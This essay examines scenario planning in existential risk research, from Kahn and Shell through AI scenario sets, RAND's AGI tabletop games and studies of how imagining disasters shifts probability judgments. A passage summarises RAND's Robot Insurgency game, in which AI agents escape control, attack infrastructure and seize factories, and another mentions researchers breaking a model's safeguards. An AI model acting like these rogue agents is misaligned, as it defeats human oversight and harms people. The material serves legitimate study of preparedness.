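# Scenario planning in existential risk research: how imagined futures shape attention and funding

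## What are scenarios, forecasts and existential risks?

Scenario planning means preparing for the future by describing several ways events could unfold and working out what to do in each. Military strategists in the United States developed it after the Second World War, and companies, governments and armed forces have used it since. Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival took it up because they have almost no past cases to count. They write stories of engineered plagues, nuclear wars and AI systems that escape human control, and rehearse some of these scenarios in exercises with officials. Politicians, journalists and philanthropists, some of whom decide which dangers get money, also come across these stories, but it is hard to establish how much the stories influence them.

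An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss could occur even if people survived, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, treat existential risks as an especially severe kind of global catastrophic risk, distinguished by the chance of recovery. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors never rebuilt.

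### One pandemic, described four ways

Suppose a laboratory alters a flu virus to study it, a technician catches the virus, and 150 million people die within a year. This event and the details that follow are invented.

A scenario is a description of one way the future could unfold, presented as plausible but not necessarily likely. For example, a scenario might begin with a technician infected with a virus flying home for a wedding. By the time a hospital notices something odd on day nineteen, the virus has reached eleven countries, and one government hides its cases to protect the tourist season. Because writers have proposed so many definitions of a scenario, *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) builds one from the parts they share: a scenario is set in the future, concerns outside forces, is possible and plausible, and takes the form of a story.

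A forecast assigns a probability to a future event and can later be scored. A forecast about the same pandemic might read: "There is a 1 percent chance that, before the end of 2035, a virus that escaped from a laboratory will kill at least 100 million people within twelve months." It leaves out the scenario's details, such as the wedding and the tourist season, but anyone can check in January 2036 whether the event happened.

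A threat model describes the causal steps that would lead to a particular catastrophe. In a threat model of a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, for example, a virus gains the ability to spread through the air, containment fails, an infected person passes it on before feeling ill, air travel carries it abroad, and vaccines arrive after the peak. A threat model does not need characters or dates. It is useful because people might prevent the catastrophe by blocking any one of the steps, such as by testing laboratory staff every day.

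In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers facing an invented crisis in a structured discussion. For example, a facilitator might tell a dozen health officials that one city has forty unexplained cases of an illness. The officials debate whether to close the city's airport, then get the next bulletin. The exercise produces a set of choices and usually some disagreements. An example from another field is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games they had run over about four years.

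In practice these forms mix. An exercise needs a scenario, and a good scenario is usually based on a threat model. Some authors also offer a detailed story as their best guess of what will happen, which makes it a scenario forecast. The best-known example is AI 2027, a story published in 2025 about the arrival of superhuman AI.

### Why the field relies on imagination

Insurers can price fire cover because thousands of houses burn every year. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability in the same way. Because nobody would be left to observe an extinction, our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that we can infer little from it about a world with technologies as powerful, and societies as dependent on one another, as today's. The closest past case they mention is a possible collapse of the human population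 about 70,000 years ago to between 3,000 and 10,000 people, perhaps after a huge volcanic eruption. The population recovered, and researchers still argue about when the collapse happened, how severe it was and whether the eruption had much to do with it.

Some existential risks have left more historical evidence than others. Geologists can at least estimate how often large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions happen from the craters and ash they leave. Engineered pathogens have no such record, and an AI system capable of taking control from humanity would be the first of its kind. To examine how catastrophes like these would unfold, researchers have to make up scenarios.

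### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn, a physicist, had the same difficulty in the 1950s. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, he studied how a nuclear war might start, proceed and end, although no two nuclear powers had ever fought one. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) made him notorious for arguing that a country could survive such a war. He then left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which took his methods to corporations. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces scenario planning from thermonuclear defence projects to its use in companies.

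Kahn and Anthony Wiener explained the method in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in the passage that now appears as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They described a scenario as an invented sequence of events that leads plausibly to some situation, with branching points where a different choice would have changed what followed. Writing one forces the analyst to work through details that an abstract treatment would skip, and makes the analyst less likely to assume that 2000 will look like 1965. Invented cases could also partly make up for the lack of real ones. Kahn and Wiener conceded in a parenthesis that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out, a limitation that matters a good deal when several dangers compete for attention.

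Shell's planners encountered Kahn's methods in the 1960s. Ted Newland had been thinking about the long term at the company's London headquarters since 1965, and Pierre Wack was a planner at Shell's French company. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2020), both took part in a 1967 Hudson Institute exercise that looked ahead to the year 2000 and tested the idea that growth could go on forever.

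At the time, Shell itself planned with a computer-driven system that projected existing trends six years ahead. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that such forecasts are dangerous because they are often accurate. Managers learn to trust them because they work while conditions are stable, and they then fail when conditions change. He gave the example of five prominent American forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, when it actually shrank by 1.8 percent.

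In September 1972, Wack's team presented six scenarios, in two families, to Shell's top managers. In the first family, oil-producing states restricted supply around 1975, when a price agreement came up for renegotiation. The team reasoned that countries such as Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they would do better to leave oil in the ground. In the second family, supply stayed plentiful. The team wrote it largely to show managers how much they would have to assume for that to happen. One of its scenarios required three miracles: rich finds in every oil region at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves to meet their customers' demand, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. In October 1973, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled.

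### Plausible or probable?

Kahn and Wack were both more interested in whether and how a future could come about than in its probability. For Kahn and Wiener, this was partly because the future was to some degree unknowable, so a critic who dismissed a scenario as divorced from reality was claiming to know a reality that did not yet exist. They valued plausibility because policymakers ignore scenarios in which people behave unrealistically. But they warned analysts not to consider only the most plausible or probable cases, because events that would have seemed absurd beforehand regularly happen.

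Wack was thinking more about managers. He believed past behaviour could not yield a single correct projection when the market was about to change, and he wanted executives to rethink how that market worked. Giving the scenarios probabilities would have hindered this, since a manager who hears that one future is the most likely can plan for it and ignore the rest. Wilkinson and Kupers, both formerly of Shell, report in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that even without probabilities, sets of three scenarios tempted managers to pick the middle one as a best guess, and that sets of two became the norm from 1989.

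The distinction remains in current usage. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) defines a scenario as plausible if it can happen, even if it is unlikely, and planners are supposed to treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

The founders were less strict than this suggests. Wilkinson and Kupers say that the American approach came to attach likelihoods to outcomes, while Newland and Wack avoided this. Yet Wack called the supply-crisis family the most likely outcome, and by 1973 he regarded a disruption as certain, with only its date and size unknown. The three-miracles scenario was also rejected as improbable. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30 percent chance of holding the reserves that the scenario required, but only a very small chance of all of them doing so together. If there were five regions with independent chances, the combined chance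 would be 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2 percent. People who call a story implausible have often made a rough estimate of this kind without writing it down.

### How good is the evidence from Shell?

Shell's experience is the standard evidence that scenario planning is profitable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that it let the company do significantly better than its rivals after the 1973 oil shock. In an anniversary book, Shell (2013) itself puts the gains in the billions of dollars, thanks to refineries and other installations that it sold or decided not to replace.

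Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, gives a more mixed account in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. He writes that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, and says he had given Shell's chairman a best guess of $10 to $12 before joining the company. The scenarios did go higher than Shell's probabilistic forecast of January 1971, which had not gone above $2.75 for 1975. Jefferson also recalls early scenario work that led Shell to invest badly. It pointed to a bigger role for coal and nuclear energy, and in 1973 Shell paid heavily for half of Gulf General Atomics, a company with a new type of reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor at a profit, and it got out.

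Historians disagree about how much Shell's scenarios mattered. Andersson writes that the management literature of the 1980s exaggerated and mythologized them. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, reports Fosbrook's doubt that they affected Shell's operating strategy at all, but argues from Wack's papers that they had some influence. But Turnbull also notes that the embargo came two years before the scenario's date, and that other oil companies were warning governments of shortages too.

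Shell's planners described a crisis driven by the producers before it came, and senior executives had heard them out. The claim that the scenarios were worth billions to Shell is much less certain, since nobody can observe what the company would have done without them. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) judge that Shell's later scenarios, though perhaps less farsighted, had far deeper impact because senior leaders were more involved in them.

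### The existential risk community

The existential risk community consists of the researchers, institutes, forums and funders who share the aim of reducing existential risk. Atomic scientists were its forerunners, but *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the field itself to the early 2000s. Its first researchers were largely transhumanists, who hope to use technology to surpass human limits. Interest and support grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, did much of the founding work. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Much of the debate takes place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two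 websites that researchers and grantmakers both read. The money comes from a few large donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna give through Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is another large donor. With so few donors, a scenario that persuades three or four people could redirect a good part of the budget, but it is just as possible that the donors' existing views determine which scenarios get written.

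Telling such cases apart requires separating three claims. The first is that people noticed a scenario: they read it, cited it or invited its authors to speak. The second, a stronger claim, is that it changed beliefs, so that readers thought a danger likelier, nearer or worse than before. The third is that it led a government, company or donor to spend differently than it otherwise would have. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next, as Wack found at Shell. His audience appreciated the 1972 presentations, and he thought he had won over a large share of the company's managers, but in the following months no more than a third of its critical decision centres acted on what they had heard.

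## How do researchers build and play out imagined catastrophes?

In 1972, Wack's team decided which futures Shell's managers would see, and anyone who builds catastrophe scenarios has to make similar decisions. They choose which uncertainties to vary and which combinations to drop. For an exercise, they also decide what has already gone wrong when play begins. These choices can favour one risk over another, often for reasons that have little to do with how likely each one is.

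### Crossing two uncertainties

In one common method, a team picks two very important questions that nobody can yet answer, takes two extreme answers to each, and combines them in a grid of four cells. The team then writes a story for each cell and checks how a plan would fare in it.

In the laboratory pandemic example, a health ministry might ask whether a vaccine will arrive in three months or eighteen, and whether governments will share doses or keep them. Together, the answers give four possible futures. A plan to buy vaccine from abroad works well if doses come quickly and exporters share them, helps, but late, if doses come slowly and exporters share them, and fails in the two futures where exporters keep everything. A stock of good masks helps in all four, so the ministry can justify buying masks without knowing which future will happen.

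But the officials chose two questions that only apply if there is a pandemic, so all four stories contain one. If they had asked whether the laboratory's containment would hold, two of the four stories would have been about an accident that went no further. A ministry that worried mostly about earthquakes would not have drawn this grid.

A grid can also have more than four cells, as in a nine-cell example from Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios. One side lists three possibilities from the economist Anton Korinek: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about twenty years, or AGI in about five. AGI has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. The other side lists three assumptions from the AI company Anthropic about how hard it will be to make AI safe. Anthropic used them to ask what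 its safety research would achieve in each case. If safety is easy, the research can demonstrate that a system is safe, and if safety is impossible, the research may be how people discover that.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also uses two axes, the speed of AI progress (fast or gradual) and control of advanced AI (a single dominant actor or several competing ones). Fast progress here means AI systems do much of the AI research and so speed up their own improvement. The Centre, a think tank in Brussels, wrote it for policymakers as part of its project Advanced AI: Possible Futures, and stopped adding new material in April 2025. It wrote five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings, rather than one story for each combination of the axes.

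In Plateau, developers run out of good training data and investors lose patience. Early in 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, stakes its future on a training run that uses five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending the result disappoints, AI shares crash, and people spend the next few years making good use of modest tools. In the other, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download. By December a group of researchers has broken its safeguards, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. The successful run therefore leads to the worse outcome. Events have already diverged from the main story, which had AI capabilities levelling off by late 2026.

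### Pruning millions of combinations

These two axes only organise the finished set. To build it, the Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis, a method for handling many uncertainties at once, because its researchers wanted to cover more than two axes would allow. The number of possible futures can quickly become too large to review individually, since it is the product of the number of values each parameter can take. Ten parameters with five values each give 5^10, or 9,765,625 futures, which would take more than eighteen years to review at one minute each without sleeping.

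Convergence Analysis puts the limit of straightforward reasoning at about four to six parameters. It cites a paper by Hua and Belfield on how enforceable EU competition law would be as AI develops. Their five parameters gave 486 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6), so they assessed each parameter separately rather than every combination. This misses any effect that depends on two parameters together. For example, AGI in twenty years might seem safer than AGI in five if timing is considered alone, but an early arrival might be better if alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) turned out to be easy.

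In morphological analysis, analysts check pairs of values instead of whole futures, which keeps the number of judgments manageable. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so analysts make 1,125 judgments instead of nearly ten million. When they decide that two values cannot go together, they can delete every future that contains both.

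The Centre's researchers listed 25 parameters and kept nine that mattered to decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least twenty countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, would sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development. The nine questions give 512 combinations. The researchers threw out those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and drafted a story for each group. They revised the drafts using comments from twenty outside experts. For example, they had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. After some experts suggested a long standoff instead, the researchers wrote both endings.

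The Centre explains where its own priorities shaped the scenarios. A parameter counted as significant only if it could change major decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go or what safety researchers work on. The researchers left job losses out of the final nine parameters because they saw them as a consequence of other parameters. They also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy and they wanted to limit the number of scenarios.

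Excluding one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 possible futures. These are reasonable grounds for choosing what officials should rehearse, but anyone who treated the finished set as a fair sample of what might happen would get too dark a view of downloadable models. The Centre considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios, which might have corrected this impression, but decided against it.

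When choosing experts, the Centre excluded people directly affiliated with the industry, but several reviewers came from Convergence Analysis and from the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027 as a single timeline with two alternative endings. The Centre's researchers also joined an informal study group, founded by Convergence Analysis, whose members criticised one another's scenarios. This probably improved the scenarios, but it also means that a resemblance between two sets of AI scenarios is only weak evidence that either is right.

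Kilian and colleagues relied more on outside experts to select their scenarios. Their study, *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, has 14 parameters with 47 values between them, according to Convergence Analysis, which makes 15,116,544 possible combinations. The team surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to find the combinations that best captured clusters in their answers. For instance, if most people who expected rapid progress also expected weak international rules, a future with both would be a good candidate. This produced four scenarios, called Balancing Act, Accelerating Change, Shadow Intelligent Networks and Emergence, and the team wrote a story for each.

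Analysts using this method still choose the parameters and the experts, but the experts' opinions largely determine which scenarios remain. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios can predict the future only as well as those opinions do. The method also tends to drop combinations that few experts expect, however terrible they would be. This is a serious drawback in existential risk research, where the unlikely cases are often the ones that matter.

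Researchers can also keep all the parameters and map how they affect one another. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, Clarke and colleagues did this with 26 parameters that influence the probability of an existential catastrophe, each with smaller parameters beneath it. A strategist can then represent a policy as a change to one part of the map. Convergence Analysis doubts that a diagram of causes and effects can capture something so complex and unprecedented.

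Convergence Analysis runs a programme called AI Clarity that uses scenarios to test strategies. Its researchers propose judging a strategy by whether it would block the path to catastrophe described in a threat model, and whether it would help humanity avoid the catastrophe in the way described in a theory of victory. A good theory of victory has to work over the long term, because small annual risks accumulate. If a strategy holds the risk at 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

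Researchers have published much less on theories of victory than on threat models, so a strategist reading the literature will find more about how things could go wrong than about how they could go well. Convergence Analysis suggests that early research should probably concentrate on narrower cases, such as those in which powerful AI arrives soon, because they are easier to analyse. This is a sensible way to start, but if many researchers do this, scenarios about the near future will become the most developed without anyone having judged them the most likely.

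### Intelligence Rising

Players make some of the choices in a role-play. In Intelligence Rising, each team decides what to develop and how to deal with its rivals, and facilitators work out the consequences, so the ending depends on what the teams do.

In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, all the players tried to gather the researchers, computing power and data that AI progress requires. American companies often clashed with American leaders over autonomous weapons, then reached a deal over policy or resources. When something disrupted the chip supply, AI development slowed but did not stop, and the game's world became less stable.

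The facilitators also reported that running the games made them more worried about an AI race, and particularly about fears over AI leading to a war. This doesn't show whether the games changed the players' beliefs.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the results of these games. If players keep drifting towards a war they never set out to start, a facilitator has learned something about how people behave under pressure. But the designers cast the players as competitors in a race and decided how much an advance in AI would be worth. If they made winning too valuable, races would repeatedly turn dangerous, and the facilitators would grow more worried each time. They could not find out whether the rules were realistic by playing more games with the same rules.

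### RAND's Infinite Potential games

In 2025 RAND, where Kahn had studied nuclear war, began running games about AGI under the name Infinite Potential. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) justify the games by arguing that officials should prepare for AGI crises in advance. They expect the US government to make AGI policy mainly in response to crises, because AGI's effects could be enormous but are very uncertain. The format comes from RAND's earlier "Day After" exercises. The designers write the crisis beforehand, as in Dark Winter, the 2001 smallpox exercise.

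A session takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people take part, usually playing the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set twelve to eighteen months in the future, in a world much like today's. In Robot Insurgency, the players learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who is behind it. They discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and have begun to take over factories. The players discuss what to do, and the facilitator asks them to reconsider their earlier advice.

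RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players badly wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses to the possible attackers were incompatible. They thought the United States should move to head off Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait if China had attacked, but would need China's help to lock down networks fast if an AI system had. They also looked for steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Many doubted that the government could shut down the dangerous machines, and they wanted a way to do so without shutting down everything else.

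Smith and colleagues "chose to lean into" the loss of human control to a rogue AI because of its stakes rather than its probability. People often describe the potential harm as very large, even though it is unclear how it might come about. To find players, the team started with officials whose offices dealt with AI, then added people from other national security agencies, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom invitees or RAND's own experts recommended. Many of the players were therefore already paying attention to AI.

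RAND has published findings on eight other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, and an American company then claims to have built it and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (RAND, 2026) covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then attacks AI infrastructure. Another RAND report draws on 26 games with five further scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, Remote Control and European Energy. RAND's centre has run hundreds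 of such simulations in total, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

Players kept asking for better ways to find out what was happening. In Viral Uplift, they gave the highest priority to disease surveillance and early warning. In Societal Warfare, they struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) took the "Day After" format to Germany, the Netherlands and France for *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, and officials there had similar trouble. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited an AI model that their government had backed. The officials had to rely on the model's developer to tell them how dangerous it was.

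This agreement is useful because early warning and independent expertise would help in many crises, whatever the details of any one story. But the format encourages such answers. RAND's researchers set out to record the issues players faced, the capabilities they wished they had and the plans they wanted written, so a session tends to end with a list of things the government lacks. A player who thought the money would do more good against another danger would have had little occasion to say so.

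Players of Two Moonshots agreed less. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Since they were responding to the same crisis, much of the difference probably came from what they already believed. It is harder to tell whether the games changed anyone's mind, because the procedure Smith and colleagues describe relies on notes of the discussion. Without a questionnaire before and after, it cannot show whether players left more worried than they arrived.

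These games also cannot show that the crises are likely. AI agents escape control in every session of Robot Insurgency because the designers wrote it that way, so running more sessions would not help estimate the likelihood of an escape. The players' actions are evidence about the response, such as which facts officials would need and which options would interfere with each other.

Rich Girven, who co-wrote the Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare reports, describes the games as a source of structured feedback for a policy field that is still largely speculative. That is fair for feedback on how ready people are, but the games provide none on how AI will behave, because the designers decide what the AI in the story does.

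*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, advises planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially where preparation is lacking. Planners can do this without agreeing on probabilities, as defence planners already do when they prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. The review's advice is sound for an agency that handles AI emergencies, but it is less helpful to a donor who has to divide money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, because all three meet those criteria.

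## Does imagining a disaster make people judge it more likely?

Many psychologists have found that people judge an event more probable after picturing it or reading how it might come about. Their studies, which date back to the 1970s, used elections, floods, diseases and diplomatic crises rather than human extinction. Sometimes the higher estimate is an error, and sometimes it corrects an earlier failure to think of something, but it is often hard to tell which from the results. RAND did not measure whether its games made a crisis seem more probable to the players.

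### The invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 about events in the following year. The participants were forecasters from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations.

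The conjunction rule is that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Any year with both an invasion and a suspension is also a year with a suspension, so the second group should have given the lower figure. Instead it gave an average of 0.47 percent, against 0.14 percent for the first group, using geometric means to keep a few very high guesses from dominating. The inconsistency is larger than this gap suggests, because suspensions can also have other causes. If invasions caused half of all suspensions, forecasters who gave the pair 0.47 percent should have given a suspension from any cause 0.94 percent, nearly seven times the first group's figure.

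The psychologists got similar results from 245 Canadian students. Students asked about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people estimated its probability at 2.2 percent on average. Those asked about a California earthquake causing such a flood gave an average estimate of 3.1 percent.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the cause in each story was responsible. People find it natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred, and a diplomatic break is quite likely after an invasion. This higher probability then raises their estimate for the whole story. In another experiment, students chose whether it was more probable that Mr. F. had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable, but 58 percent picked it. When the psychologists gave the age to an unrelated Mr. G. instead, so that it no longer helped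 to explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29 percent.

Adding a motive to an imagined event can make people judge it more likely. One group of students ranked the possible crimes of a man under police investigation, including that he had killed an employee. Another group's list included the same killing but added that he did it to keep the employee from talking to the police. The second group ranked the killing as more probable, although he could have had many other motives. Writers of disaster scenarios add a similar motive whenever they explain why a government hid its first cases of a disease.

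### Who made the mistake?

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that this also rules out an innocent explanation. The first group cannot have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because nobody had mentioned an invasion to them.

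Loosemore (2006) suggested a different explanation in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, a reply to a draft that Yudkowsky had posted to a mailing list. The students who read only about a flood may not have thought of earthquakes, and may have given a low number because they remembered no ordinary flood that had killed so many people. The other students may have taken it for granted that an earthquake could cause a flood, and in effect estimated the chance of a deadly earthquake. Loosemore acknowledged that this explanation was untested.

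If he is right, the two averages still cannot both be correct, but the answers to the shorter question may be further off. The detailed version would have reminded people of a real cause they had overlooked. This is consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's own conclusion that people overestimate events that are easy to think of or that fit a familiar pattern, underestimate other events, or do both.

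The wording of a question also makes a big difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages, 65 percent gave a higher figure for men over 55 who had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 percent made this error, and only 11 percent did among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. They had picked problems that would produce errors, so these figures don't measure how often people make them in ordinary life.

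The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in this field do not violate probability theory. That dispute matters less to funders. A foundation that relied on the Istanbul averages would spend more on preventing a diplomatic break caused by an invasion than on preventing a break from any cause, including an invasion.

### Picturing the event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely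 to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but predictions of the team's season record showed no such effect.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, but this made no further difference. He attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

If people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can imagine it, trying to picture one that is hard to imagine should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining a disease made people think they were more likely to catch it when it was easy to imagine, and less likely when it was hard. This may affect how people compare existential risks. Most people have seen photographs of a mushroom cloud or a crowded hospital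 ward, but there are no photographs of AI systems taking control from humanity. A reader who tries to picture that and fails might become less worried. Authors who want readers to take the danger seriously therefore have a reason to supply dates, names and places, as in AI 2027.

Sherman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which homeowners who had imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. So imagining something can affect spending, at least on a small purchase for one's own pleasure. A donor deciding whether to fund work on pandemics or nuclear war is in a very different position, because both disasters are easy to imagine in some detail and money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

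A more recent experiment found no effect. For *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) published their study plan in advance, then randomly assigned 277 people in Norway to four groups. One group vividly imagined sitting in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad and hearing explosions and shooting nearby. Another imagined the same scene on a past holiday, a third thought about terrorism in general terms, and the fourth did none of these. The first group imagined the scene as intended, but rated the risk of six kinds of attack no higher than the other groups did.

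Bø and Wolff chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a small effect. Their participants also rated risk, which combines how likely an attack is with how bad it would be. Terrorist attacks in tourist cities had been in the news for years, so participants may already have been able to picture one easily. If so, a story should most affect how readers judge dangers they have seldom thought about, and engineered pathogens and rogue AI fit that description better than terrorism does.

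Where imagining a disaster does make people judge it more likely, emotion may be part of the reason. *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, a 2016 study, linked mental images to perceived risk through negative feelings and stress. Some volunteers wrote down three bad consequences of risks such as ignoring persistent medical problems, while the others did simple sums. People doing sums are not thinking about the risk, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of picturing a danger from the effect of being reminded of it.

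Imagination can also make people's risk judgments more accurate. Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues found in 2021 that people judged pandemic risks better when they were given facts and also imagined the consequences, according to MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*. The facts were probably essential, since people can't learn how often infections happen by imagining one.

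### Splitting a disaster into cases

Tversky later worked with Derek Koehler on a theory that covers many of these results. In *Support Theory* (1994), they proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

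P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. When someone splits A into specific cases, the cases usually have more support between them than the general description did. The resulting rise in the total probability is the unpacking effect. "An accident" brings less to mind than "a car crash, a drowning, an electrocution or some other accident", although the two descriptions cover exactly the same deaths.

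Suppose a reader gives 5 units of support to a pandemic killing 100 million people by 2035 and 95 to no such pandemic occurring, for a judged probability of 5 percent. A report then divides the pandemic into a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident and a deliberate attack, and the reader gives these 4, 3 and 2 units. The judged probability rises to 9/104, or about 8.7 percent, though the actual risk has not changed.

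Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the report also described how health officials might catch an outbreak early, and support for "no such pandemic" rose from 95 to 170, the estimate would fall back to about 5 percent. Theories of victory are scarcer than threat models, so anyone who reads widely about a risk will see the catastrophe broken into many cases and survival left as a single phrase, which should raise their estimate of the risk.

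The theory does not show that 8.7 percent is a worse estimate than 5 percent, since the reader may have forgotten about laboratory accidents until the report mentioned them. But if a funder's estimate for pandemics comes from a report with twelve cases and the estimate for nuclear war comes from a single question, part of the difference between the estimates will be due to the format.

### The experts on Canada

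Scenario consultants tell their clients that imagining a wider range of futures will cure them of overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this by having political experts work through many scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open* (2006).

Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. Afterwards, the experts judged every outcome more likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities added up to 158 percent. Someone who believed those numbers would pay $1.58 for a set of tickets, one for each outcome, that was certain to return only $1.

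Tetlock's explanation resembles the unpacking effect. The experts began with the vague idea that Canada might fall apart, then moved on to particular cases. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta leans toward the United States. These scenarios were vivid and plausible, so the experts found it increasingly hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

The experts also raised their probabilities for things that did not happen, so they became less accurate as well as less consistent. This is weaker evidence than the total of 158 percent, which no outcome could have justified. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, so an expert who had thought secession quite likely was not being foolish.

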